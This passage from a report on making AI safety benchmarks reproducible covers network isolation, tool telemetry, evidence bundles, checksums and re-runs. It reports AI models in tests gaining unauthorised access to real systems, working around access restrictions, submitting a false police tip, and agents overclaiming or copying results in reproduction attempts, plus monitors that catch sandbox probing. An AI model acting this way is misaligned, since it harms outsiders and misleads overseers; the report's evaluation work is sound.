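An open network also lets the agent affect people outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

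Tests unrelated to hacking can also cause harm. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form there saying it might have information about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

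Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, including some in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the cut will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

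### Tools that report to their makers

Even if the agent has no network access, the programs around it may send telemetry. vLLM, the model server discussed earlier, sends usage data by default. The example in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection*, from the old version 0.4.0, includes a random identifier, the cloud provider, processor, memory, GPU type and count, operating-system kernel version, model architecture and number format, but no prompts or answers. Benchmark authors should publish most of these details anyway.

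Hugging Face, which hosts models and makes software for running them, collects similar data. Its text-generation server reports the GPU's model, driver, temperature and power draw, among other things, according to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*. The company's libraries also have telemetry, so a harness that loads a model or questions through one of them may send data that the harness's own documentation doesn't mention. Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* lists the data that one training library sends, which includes the GPU model but no file paths, model names or dataset names. It also notes that the receiving server can see the sender's internet address.

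Claude Code sends data out through several separate channels. It sends Anthropic figures on speed, reliability and usage, without code or file paths, and sends error reports to Sentry, an error-tracking company. Before its web tool opens a page, it also sends Anthropic the website's name to check against a list of blocked sites.

| Tool | Sent by default | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Hardware, model architecture and server settings | `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` or `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` |
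| Hugging Face's text-generation server | Hardware details | The `--usage-stats` option |
| Hugging Face libraries | Varies by library | `HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` |
| Claude Code, usage figures | Speed, reliability and usage patterns | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` |
| Claude Code, error reports | Error logs | `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING=1` |
| Claude Code, website check | The name of each site | `skipWebFetchPreflight: true` in the settings file |

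Two teams that use the same tool can have different defaults. Claude Code sends usage figures and error reports by default when the model comes directly from Anthropic, but normally doesn't when it comes through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The website check runs by default in every case, and it keeps running even when `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` is set to turn off the other channels.

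The website check can change a result. If a team gets Claude through Amazon and blocks all other connections, the check can't reach Anthropic and the web tool fails. In a test of whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page, the agent would never see the page and so would look safe. The team has to allow connections to Anthropic's address or turn the check off, and it should record which it did. If the check is on, a later change to the list of blocked sites could also change what the agent can read.

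### Confidential tasks and offline runs

Authors sometimes keep part of a benchmark secret so that no model can train on it. Judging by their makers' descriptions, the usage reports above reveal little about the tasks, but they could show that someone at a particular address is testing an unreleased type of model.

With a hosted model, ordinary requests expose much more, because the provider receives every prompt and response. Anthropic normally keeps Claude Code data from commercial customers for 30 days and doesn't train on it unless the customer opts in. If the owner of a personal account allows their data to be used to improve models, Anthropic keeps it for five years and trains on it. Running secret tasks from such an account could put them in the next model's training data.

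Only an open-weight model allows a fully offline run. The team first downloads the weights, the image and any packages, then disconnects. Turning telemetry off does not block all network access. An example command in Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* disables vLLM's usage reports but still lets the software contact Hugging Face's site, from which it fetches models. A separate setting, `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`, stops those connections. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond F1* that they tested security scanners offline with telemetry disabled.

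An offline run is also a good test of whether a benchmark will last. If the benchmark finishes on a disconnected machine that has only the published files, other people can still run it after the original websites are gone.

### Checking that a run sent nothing

Settings that turn off data sending are enough only if they work in every program, and testers may not know about all the programs that send data. A safer approach is to block all outgoing connections from the machine or container except those to addresses the run needs, and to log every attempt, including blocked ones. The published log then shows where connections went, but not what data was sent over encrypted connections to approved addresses. On a safety benchmark, the log can also help the grader by recording an agent's attempt to send a confidential file to an outside site, even if the block stops it.

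The network block needs testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Before each run, a short script in the sandbox can try to load a known web page and confirm that it fails. The same script should be able to load the page on an open network. Otherwise, a broken script could make the block appear to work.

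Searching transcripts afterwards is a weaker check. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three of the four cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts with internet access that it had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This found no other case as serious, but few teams have the resources for such a search. Transcripts may also not record the tools' telemetry.

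The tools' own records help a little. vLLM saves a copy of its report in a file anyone can read, and Anthropic labels the lines about its own telemetry in Claude Code's debug log. But a trial run on an automated software-testing service can mislead, because the Hugging Face training library sends nothing when it detects one. A team that saw no traffic there might wrongly expect none on its own machines.

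Monitoring can also interrupt the test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now uses a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A benchmark with a safeguard like this should report interrupted attempts separately, as with attempts that reach a memory or time limit.

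### What a closed network leaves out

Many jobs need the internet. Programmers look up documentation, and an office assistant may have to book a train. Jain accepts that some tests should allow broad access because using the internet well is part of the task, and asks only that testers decide what they want to measure and that they report the set-up.

Local copies work well for some websites. OpenAgentSafety can include ownCloud because ownCloud is open source and anyone can install it, but benchmark developers can't install a copy of a bank's or an airline's website. They can record pages from the real site and replay them, but the recording won't include results for searches that nobody made while recording. A simulated site can respond to whatever its developers planned for, but it is usually simpler and tidier than a real one, and an agent may recognise it as a test.

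In the Philadelphia case, a copy of the police form would have recorded the same false tip without troubling anyone. But the test uncovered the case because it picked live pages at random. To make a copy, a benchmark author would have had to think of that form in advance.

For a published safety score, the closed network should be the default, since it protects outsiders and lets others repeat the run. A team that also needs results from the live web can report them separately, with the dates of the run and a saved copy of every page the agent received. Others could then regrade those attempts but not re-run them under the same conditions.

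## Publishing the evidence: transcripts, configuration records and checksums

Readers cannot check a published percentage on its own, even if the model, machine, software and network were held fixed. They also need an evidence bundle, and its required contents depend on whether they want to recompute the score from the saved verdicts, regrade the saved outputs or re-run the benchmark.

| Check | What the reader needs |
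|---|---|
| Recompute the score | The verdict on every attempt and the rule for combining verdicts, including how to count void attempts |
| Regrade the outputs | The task texts, transcripts and reference answers, the sandbox's final files, and the grader's code or the judge model's version and instructions |
| Re-run the benchmark | The tasks, harness and container images, with records of the model, hardware baseline and network rules |

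Recomputing scores takes minutes and can change a conclusion. In OpenAgentSafety, for example, counting every attempt reversed the order of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Readers can do the calculation both ways if the verdict for every attempt is published. Regrading takes more computation, because a judge model may have to read thousands of transcripts.

### A record for one attempt

This invented record describes one attempt at a task like *leak-wages* with an open-weight model. Three dots stand for the rest of each hash.

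```
{
  "task": "payroll-upload",
  "attempt": "3 of 5",
  "run_date": "2026-11-12",
  "model": {"weights": "sha256:9c41...", "format": "BF16",
            "gpu": "1 x H100", "temperature": 0},
  "harness_commit": "7be02d1...",
  "image_digest": "sha256:51fa...",
  "limits": {"cores": 4, "memory_gb": "2 guaranteed, 6 ceiling",
             "hours": 8},
  "network": "blocked",
  "ended": "agent finished",
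  "tokens": {"input": 48210, "output": 3904},
  "transcript": {"file": "payroll-3.jsonl", "hash": "sha256:e07d..."},
  "final_files": {"file": "payroll-3.tar", "hash": "sha256:b3c8..."},
  "grades": [
    {"grader": "script", "verdict": "safe"},
    {"grader": "judge model", "verdict": "unsafe",
     "reason": "began uploading the payroll file, then cancelled"}
  ]
}
```

The graders disagree because the script checked only the final files, where nothing was wrong. A reader with a stricter standard can count the attempt as unsafe because the record gives each grader's verdict instead of a single "safe". Readers can also tell from "3 of 5" that there should be four more records of the same task.

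The harness should write these records itself, because people forget settings. Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source agent programs save a similar file at the end of each run. They also supply a script that checks the file's form, which would catch a missing field but not an implausible value, such as a temperature of 999.

### What a checksum proves

A checksum, such as one produced by SHA-256, is a fixed-length value computed from a file's contents. The SHA-256 checksum of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter in a long transcript changes the checksum just as completely, and SHA-256 is designed to make it impractical to construct a different file with the same checksum. If the checksum readers compute from their own copy matches the published one, they know they have the same file the authors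 hashed.

A checksum can reveal a changed transcript only if the checksum itself is kept somewhere safe. Anyone who can replace a transcript on a website can usually replace the checksum beside it, so authors should also put the checksums, or one checksum of the whole list, in the paper or in an archive that records the date.

A checksum is not evidence that a run was honest or that the published bundle is complete. A team could invent a transcript and publish a matching checksum for it, or run 500 attempts, delete the 100 worst and publish correct checksums for the other 400. Readers can spot missing attempts if the team publishes a list of planned attempts before the run, as in Gringras's pre-registered study. But the team could still run the whole list several times in private and publish only the best run.

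### What benchmark papers disclose

Few published results come with this much detail. After failing to reconcile two SWE-bench scores, Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited twelve well-known benchmark papers in May 2026. Eight introduced agent benchmarks. The other four introduced older static benchmarks, in which a model answers questions or writes short programs without tools. The audit covered five fields:

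- benchmark identity, which includes the version, the set of tasks and the version of the grader;
- the harness, with its prompt, tools, stopping rule and container image;
- inference settings, such as the server software, temperature and date of the run;
- cost, in tokens, time or money;
- a breakdown of failures, with a count for each cause.

A field scored 1 if the paper and its code repository disclosed the information, 0.5 if they disclosed part of it and 0 if they disclosed none. A paper's overall score was the average of its scores on the fields that applied to it.

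| Field | Eight agent papers | Four static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models. Cost figures would show whether a score came from one attempt per task or from the best of a thousand attempts. All eight also lost marks for the harness because they gave no image digests. AgentBench, which tests agents in eight simulated environments, scored highest at 0.70, partly because it counts failures by type. SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20.

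The gap between static and agent papers is less certain than the averages suggest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that the harness field, which static papers don't have, pulls the agent average down, but leaving that field out of their table lowers the average to 0.36. The cost field is a bigger problem. MBPP, a static set of short programming problems, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench got 0 for reporting the same kind of information. Giving MBPP a 0 too would reduce the static average to 0.59.

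One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of the scores. For two of the agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor used only the abstract and the code repository because the web version had failed to convert, so the auditor may have missed details in the full text. The finding about digests is more reliable than the averages because a digest is easy to recognise. The audit's evidence is public, including the scoring sheet, the rulebook and notes on each paper, so others can rescore the papers.

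*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger automated survey, also found many gaps. It processed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, and 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside reports included 16.6% of these settings and the developers' reports included none. The survey uses structured records, so it may count a setting as missing when it appears only in the text of a paper.

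### A full release and a partial one

Lan and colleagues show how complete a bundle can be. They ran offline tests of three programs that scan AI model files for malicious code. The same kind of bundle would suit a safety benchmark, although these scanners are not language models. Each scanner examined 170 files, and they report that all 510 expected execution records are present, with none duplicated or unexpected. The bundle also contains a checksum for every test file, the scanners' versions and raw outputs, and a ledger of how reviewers interpreted each output. A script calculates the published results from these files, so nobody has to copy numbers by hand.

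Readers can use these records to apply a different scoring rule. Lan and colleagues sort the files into groups of close variants, 70 of them malicious. One scanner, ModelScan, has a perfect accuracy score because it made no errors on the groups for which it reached a verdict. But it reached no verdict on 48 of the malicious groups. If those count as misses, ModelScan found 22 of 70, or 31%. A company that relied on ModelScan alone would need to know the second figure. Lan and colleagues also report the missing verdicts themselves, so readers don't need the raw files to discover the problem.

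The bundle's one gap is that Lan and colleagues kept no record of the machine's processor, memory or storage. They therefore warn against applying their scan times to other computers, although the scanners' times differed widely, with a median of 14.3 seconds for ModelScan and 0.065 seconds for Fickling. The bundle was easy to publish because the test files are synthetic and the data include no one's private records.

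In May 2026, Li and colleagues released the scripts and compact result summaries from their comparison of four agent-safety benchmarks, but left out about 700 MB of full logs. Readers can use the summaries to recompute the table of scores and the finding that the benchmarks rank models differently, but not to regrade the runs.

A regrade would be most useful for AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. GPT-5.4 judged every model's attempts, including its own, and its unsafe score of 0.04 tied for the lowest among the eleven models with a result. That score may well be right, and Li and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias, but without the transcripts nobody can regrade the attempts with a different judge. At 700 MB, the transcripts would fit on a single CD, so size is a weak reason for leaving them out.

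### Two shared formats

The logs that Li and colleagues left out came from Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that writes a log for every run. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, each log contains the task, the model and its settings, the overall results, token counts and any errors. It also contains the input, output, target answer and score for each item. A status field shows whether the run finished, and readers should check it before using the results.

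Inspect can save logs as plain text or in its own compressed format, which typically takes an eighth of the space. Agent logs used to grow especially fast because every request to the model repeats the conversation so far. Newer versions of Inspect store repeated messages only once and compress the files better. UK AISI has seen logs from typical agent benchmarks shrink to a tenth of their size. If the 700 MB of logs predate this change, converting them might bring the total down to roughly 70 MB.

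Inspect's default settings don't save everything a bundle needs. They keep the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. A team that wants to publish every raw request has to add the option `--log-model-api`. Inspect also saves the identifiers that many providers attach to requests. A provider could use them to confirm that a request took place, but outsiders can't look them up.

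If someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original score and can record who changed it and why. But the log is an ordinary file, so anyone who knows the format can still falsify it, including the edit history. A checksum published soon after the run would expose such a change.

Downloaded logs also carry a security risk. Inspect's command for resuming an interrupted run executes code named in the log, so UK AISI warns users to retry only logs they trust. People who only want to read the transcripts don't need this command.

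An Inspect log describes a run of one harness, while *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for results from any harness, leaderboard or paper. Each record has blocks for the source of the result, the model and how the tester accessed it, the settings, and the scores. An optional file holds the individual prompts and outputs. The scores block records whether lower is better, because 0.31 is a good result on a measure of toxic language but a poor one on a programming test.

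The format accepts incomplete records. This makes the collection much larger, since a strict standard would have excluded many existing results. By May 2026 it had results for 22,235 models. But a record may not contain enough information to regrade the results or even compare them fairly. Automatic checks confirm that a record has the right form but can't confirm that its contents are true.

Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody can alter it, so contributors have to issue a correction or retraction instead. The collection keeps conflicting results. For example, the model LLaMA 65B has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, because two teams used different harnesses. Batzner and colleagues provide a converter for Inspect logs, so a team that uses Inspect can publish both the full log as evidence and a short Every Eval Ever record that makes the result easy to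 find.

### Version numbers and old results

Saved outputs are also useful when a benchmark changes. Terminal-Bench now uses three-part version numbers that indicate what users should do with results from the previous version:

| Example | Typical change | Old results |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0.0 to 5.0.0 | New tasks, reworded prompts, different tools or time limits | Re-run |
| 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | A less strict grading script, or a closed loophole | Regrade |
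| 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Corrected documentation | Reuse |

The August 2026 release became version 4.0 instead of 3.1 because it changed the agents' time and memory limits. The developers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Of the eight, the latest models solved two every time and refused to attempt two others, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

Terminal-Bench also counts removing tasks as a reason to re-run. A removal alone would not require new runs if per-task results were public, because readers could drop the eight tasks and recalculate the average.

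Regrading works only if the bundle contains whatever the new grader examines. If a revised script checks a server log that nobody saved, old results need a full re-run, even though the version number marks the change as a regrade. Terminal-Bench puts pinning the version of a downloaded package in the third category, reuse, but reusing old results is safe only if earlier runs used the same version or one that behaves the same way.

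### Faults found in saved outputs

Transcripts often show that the grader marked a correct answer as wrong. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* gives an example where Inspect marked several answers as incorrect but had failed to extract any answer from some of them. The model may have given the right answer in an unexpected format, which readers can check only by looking at the saved output.

Saved attempts also helped expose much larger problems in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark on which Cursor's reviewer found agents looking up known fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. OpenAI first used an automated filter to examine the instructions, model attempts and tests for the 731 public tasks, and the filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken.

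Two reviews of those 286 tasks then ran in parallel. In one, AI agents with access to each task's code ran tests and studied common failures, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers judged each task themselves before consulting the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%, which puts the 30% estimate between the two results.

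Some tasks had tests that required details the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. Others had instructions that left out a requirement or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Still others had tests so incomplete that unfinished work could pass. Some of these faults therefore lower scores, while others raise them.

The estimate could also be too low or too high. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks among them. But the reviewers saw only suspect tasks and could read the reasons for suspicion, which may have made them more likely to find fault. The two reviews also differed on how common some faults were. For example, the engineers chose incomplete tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

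Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate OpenAI reports is 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It could have passed some of these because the tests were incomplete, and others because it looked up the fix.

OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation to use SWE-Bench Pro. Its models compete on such benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. If a benchmark's transcripts are public, an outside group can check the benchmark without relying on any developer's account.

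### Reasons to withhold files

Some files should stay private. A transcript in which a model writes a working attack could help a criminal, and one from a test on live websites may contain people's names or a password. Published test items can also end up in the training data of later models. These risks rarely justify withholding the whole bundle.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) decided file by file what to publish in *Malicious SkillBench*. Their benchmark tests whether security software can recognise malicious "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes code that people install to give an agent new abilities. It contains 9,740 skills, of which 7,505 are malicious. Wang and colleagues published the exact text of all but five, from which they removed sensitive login details. They state that these five texts differ from the ones they tested, though five items in 9,740 could hardly change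 a score.

Wang and colleagues publish the labels, sources, checksums and division into training and test items. They cannot share every full package, because some licences forbid redistribution. For the restricted packages, they identify the exact version of the source and provide a checksum and instructions for obtaining it. Readers who download a package can then use the checksum to confirm that it is the one in the benchmark. If Wang and colleagues later correct a label, they will issue a new release and keep the old one available.

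Publishing thousands of malicious skills helps attackers little, because all but 186 of the texts were already in public datasets. Those 186 came from other researchers' saved snapshots. Files of malicious skills should carry a clear warning, which some safety repositories lack. The case for publishing is weaker for a transcript in which a new model devises a new attack, so authors can publish the verdict, settings and checksum and share the transcript only with researchers they have vetted.

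Keeping test items out of training data requires keeping the whole prompt secret, not just removing sensitive details. MLCommons, the organisation behind MLPerf, also runs AILuminate, a benchmark of how often chatbots give hazardous answers. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate Security* that the benchmark has a practice set of prompts for developers and a hidden official set, meant to deter them from tuning a model to the test. MLCommons has also published 1,200 prompts as a demonstration set, which anyone can use to try the method and compare models, but not to recompute an official grade.

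AILuminate's draft test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) is even harder for outsiders to check. It covers only open-weight models, which anyone could retest, but MLCommons doesn't name the models in its draft benchmark results, so readers don't know which ones to test.

Goel and colleagues list the files that an organisation should keep for its auditors, including the benchmark version, the grader's settings, a description of the machine, and a log of prompts and responses with hashes. This is nearly a full evidence bundle, but the public might not see it.

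Each approach suits its benchmark. Malicious SkillBench's skills are mostly public already, so hiding them would achieve little, although developers can now train their detectors on the test items. AILuminate's official prompts are new to the developers whose models it grades, so keeping them secret protects the grades. However, the public has to trust that MLCommons used the same prompts for everyone and graded the answers correctly.

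Organisers who keep a benchmark's prompts hidden can publish a checksum of each prompt before the test, then release the prompts and the models' answers when they retire the prompts. Readers can then confirm that nobody swapped a prompt after seeing the results, and they can regrade the answers themselves. Before computing each checksum, the organisers should add a long random string to the prompt and keep it secret until they release the prompt. Otherwise, anyone could check guesses at a short prompt against its checksum.

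## What happened when others ran the benchmarks

An evidence bundle lets others check an existing score. To produce a new score, they first have to get the benchmark's code running, which for many safety benchmarks means repairing it. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code of all 31 benchmarks they could find on jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material a model reads) and hallucination (false statements that a model makes up). These benchmarks were published between November 2022 and November 2024.

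Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, separately copied each benchmark's code to a server, followed the instructions and tried to run the example scripts. They gave up on a benchmark if it still didn't run after four hours of setup and debugging. If their results differed, Chu and colleagues counted the better one. The work took more than 220 hours.

| Outcome | Benchmarks | Share |
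|---|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 | 39% |
| Ran after changes | 9 | 29% |
| Did not run | 3 | 10% |
| Only data, or no public code | 7 | 23% |

Of the 21 benchmarks that ran, nine needed changes first. Chu and colleagues write that 61% of the repositories need changes before they run, but that figure includes the ten benchmarks that never ran or had no code.

The most common faults were mismatched library versions and file paths that didn't exist on the testers' machine. Only 16% of the benchmarks had a flawless installation guide, and another 13% had one that worked but left out version numbers. A container image would have avoided many of these problems, but only one benchmark offered one.

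Only two of the 31 benchmarks (6%) came with guidance on ethical use. JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark without such guidance, has a companion repository with 1,803 saved answers to harmful requests. Its developers marked 940 of them as successful jailbreaks, and anyone can read them as plain text without seeing a warning. Saved answers are useful for regrading, so Chu and colleagues recommend adding a prominent warning to such files.

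These results probably overstate how well the benchmarks run, because the testers knew the field and only the better attempt counted. The agreement figures in the paper imply that two of the repositories ran for only one of the two researchers. Newer benchmarks may do better. Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement over the two years in whether the code ran, but they had only two benchmarks from the first half of 2023 and three from the second half of 2024, too few to show a trend.

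### One fault, two repairs

Much of the trouble came from one library that programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models. Version 1.0 replaced the commands that older programs used. Of the 27 benchmarks with a public repository, 21 use this library. Four of them use the old commands without specifying the version they need, so they stop with an error for anyone who installs the newest version. Two others mix old and new commands, so no version of the library works for the whole program.

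One researcher repaired these programs by rewriting the commands according to OpenAI's migration guide. The other added code that translated old commands into new ones, or altered the library itself. Both methods worked, and researchers who used different methods could truthfully report that they had run the same benchmark.

Their scores could still differ. Suppose a jailbreak test sends 200 harmful requests and the model's service fails to answer ten of them. One repaired program resends those requests, while the other stores empty answers, which the grader counts as refusals. This difference could change the rate of harmful answers by up to five percentage points. Chu and colleagues didn't measure how much the two repairs changed any score. If the authors had named a library version, most users would not have needed a repair.

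Benchmarks with runnable code gained citations faster than those without accessible code (*p* = 0.004), but benchmarks whose code needed changes had no significant advantage. Code quality, measured by automatic tools that check style and complexity, was not significantly related to citations. Author prominence was, with a correlation of 0.71 between the citation rate and the highest h-index (a measure of how often other papers cite a researcher's work) among a benchmark's authors. These results don't prove that working code attracts citations, since well-known teams may also have more help with their software. But they give authors little reason to tidy code that already runs, or to keep it running after publication.

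### A test before release

Authors can find many of these faults themselves by trying their package on a clean machine. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) describe such a test, which they ran in November 2026. Their benchmark measures whether an office agent checks that a request is permitted before acting on it. In one task, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The policy table allows supervisors to approve up to 100,000, but a later notice has lowered the limit to 50,000.

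Zhao and Lin gave the package to a language model that had not helped build the benchmark. The model couldn't even copy the code, because the package contained only recent changes and not the earlier version they built on. Authors can easily miss this fault, since their own computers already have the earlier version.

Once it had the missing piece, the model built new container images and replayed 108 reference trajectories, prepared sequences of actions with known scores. All 108 received the expected score, with the same number of tool calls as before. The model also recalculated 5,625 statistics from the saved results, and all of them matched. It recorded 11 obstacles in the package or its environment, which Zhao and Lin addressed in a new version.

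Zhao and Lin call this "author-side" evidence, not independent replication. They arranged the test, and no outsider could have repeated it because the benchmark was not yet public. The replay also left out the models whose safety the benchmark measures. The replay is good evidence that the harness and grader work the same way on a fresh machine, but another team that reruns the models could still get different safety rates.

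A grader can also produce scores that are reproducible but wrong. Zhao and Lin's original grader reproduced all 20,022 saved scores but judged only 178 of 284 specially written test cases correctly. For many tasks with legitimate requests, it did not check whether the agent also did something harmful. Their revised grader judged 266 of the 284 cases correctly.

### From running to confirming

Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, studied research on AI systems that test reported security flaws in software by trying to trigger them. Chen distinguishes four levels of success:

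1. The files are available to the public.
2. The program runs to the end.
3. It gives a signal, such as a crash or a success message.
4. The signal confirms the claim, because it comes from the particular flaw and nothing else.

To test the last level, Chen ran the same attack on a patched version of the software and gave the vulnerable version harmless input. A genuine signal should disappear in both cases.

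Many items failed at each level. A little over half of the 104 papers had publicly available files. Chen tried to run the files from 18 of these papers, and about four in ten failed even after small repairs. For the last two levels, Chen used a single benchmark with 102 cases. About six in ten runs gave no signal. Where Chen could compare a signal with the fixed software, two thirds of the signals appeared there too, so they were not evidence of the flaw. Only two cases passed every check, though Chen had not completed all the checks on the rest. These figures can't be multiplied into one overall rate, because the first two levels cover papers and the last two cover cases from one benchmark.

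Some of the false signals came from carelessly written scripts. One printed its success message without testing for the claimed effect. In more than half of the 102 cases, the script named a different flaw from the one its folder was supposed to test. Someone who only checked that the program ran and reported success would have missed both problems.

Safety benchmarks can use the same kind of check. For *leak-wages*, a tester could run the grading script once after uploading only the permitted documents and once after also uploading the wages file. If the script returns 1 in the first case or 0 in the second, it is grading incorrectly, and a re-run that matches the published score would only repeat the error.

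### Agents that attempt the re-run

AI agents could do much of this work. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The papers cover machine learning in general and not just safety. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result in advance, along with a tolerance and a budget of GPU time. Each agent tried each paper once. The success rate depended on what the paper's authors had released:

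| Released by the authors | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The four agents succeeded in 73 of their 400 attempts. Most failed attempts ended with GPU time left, having used 29% of their budget on average, so larger budgets would probably not have helped much. In 63 attempts, the agent rewrote the method but didn't check any part of its version against the paper's numbers.

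The agents often misjudged whether they had succeeded. They claimed to have reproduced 128 results, but a separate language model confirmed 73 from the logs and saved outputs. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and had 10, while the best agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, claimed 19 and had 27. The language model's verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

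In nine attempts, the agent repeated a number from the authors' files instead of measuring it. This error would be especially damaging when checking a safety score, because a false score would appear to have been independently confirmed. An agent's report of a successful re-run should therefore include the transcripts and outputs from that re-run.

Another 76 attempts followed the paper's method but produced results outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions on the same computers to compare with, so they can't say how many of these misses were the agent's fault. Some may have come from random variation, different hardware or errors in the papers. They mention a 2019 study in which Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. That rate is far higher than the agents' 15%, but the papers and conditions were different.

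The success rates probably understate what agents can do now, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. They also report that recent models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, an older test that uses only papers whose code is known to work. So agents may be good at re-running a benchmark when its package works, which gives benchmark authors another reason to test the package on a clean machine.

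### Old scores and new scores

After getting a safety benchmark to run, an outside team still has to compare its new score with the published one, and such comparisons are rarely published. Outside teams usually run safety benchmarks for other purposes. Li and colleagues, for example, ran AgentHarm, AgentDojo and InjecAgent themselves for their comparison of rankings. They used the developers' scores for the fourth benchmark, ODCV-Bench, so that part is not an outside re-run.

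*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports the results of running SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, five times on the same model at a temperature of 0.7. The scores varied enough that one lucky or unlucky run could have changed how the results were interpreted, and they varied more for models that had received extra training. If an outsider's score differs from the published one, this variation may therefore be the only reason.

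### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments have set up AI safety institutes that test models together, which could in principle provide independent re-runs. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such test of agents covered so far in this report, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission. They took tasks from AgentDojo, AgentHarm, InjecAgent, ToolEmu and other public benchmarks, turned some questions into instructions to act, wrote new tools and translated the tasks into eight languages. These changes were too large for the results to be compared with the original scores. Singapore's institute then ran the main tests, and the others mostly checked and analysed the results in their own languages.

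A report can therefore name many more institutes than actually ran the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) makes this point about another joint test, of safety in ten languages. Singapore's institute ran both models on its own platform. Kenya's contributors assessed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but they did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test, and the records do not show that they had the right to.

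The cybersecurity part of Seah and colleagues' exercise was more widely shared. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists its AI Office as one of three members that ran these tests; the other two were the British and Australian institutes. They used two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and InterCode, and started from the same settings: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then varied different settings to see what changed.

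Most of the changes made little difference. Removing the agents' Python tool, for instance, had no significant effect on the success rate, partly because the agents could still run Python from the command line. Results varied a great deal between attempts at the same task. On InterCode, one model solved 39 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 45. Someone who reruns each task only once could easily get the opposite result on many of them. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell with more attempts, then levelled off after about the fifth.

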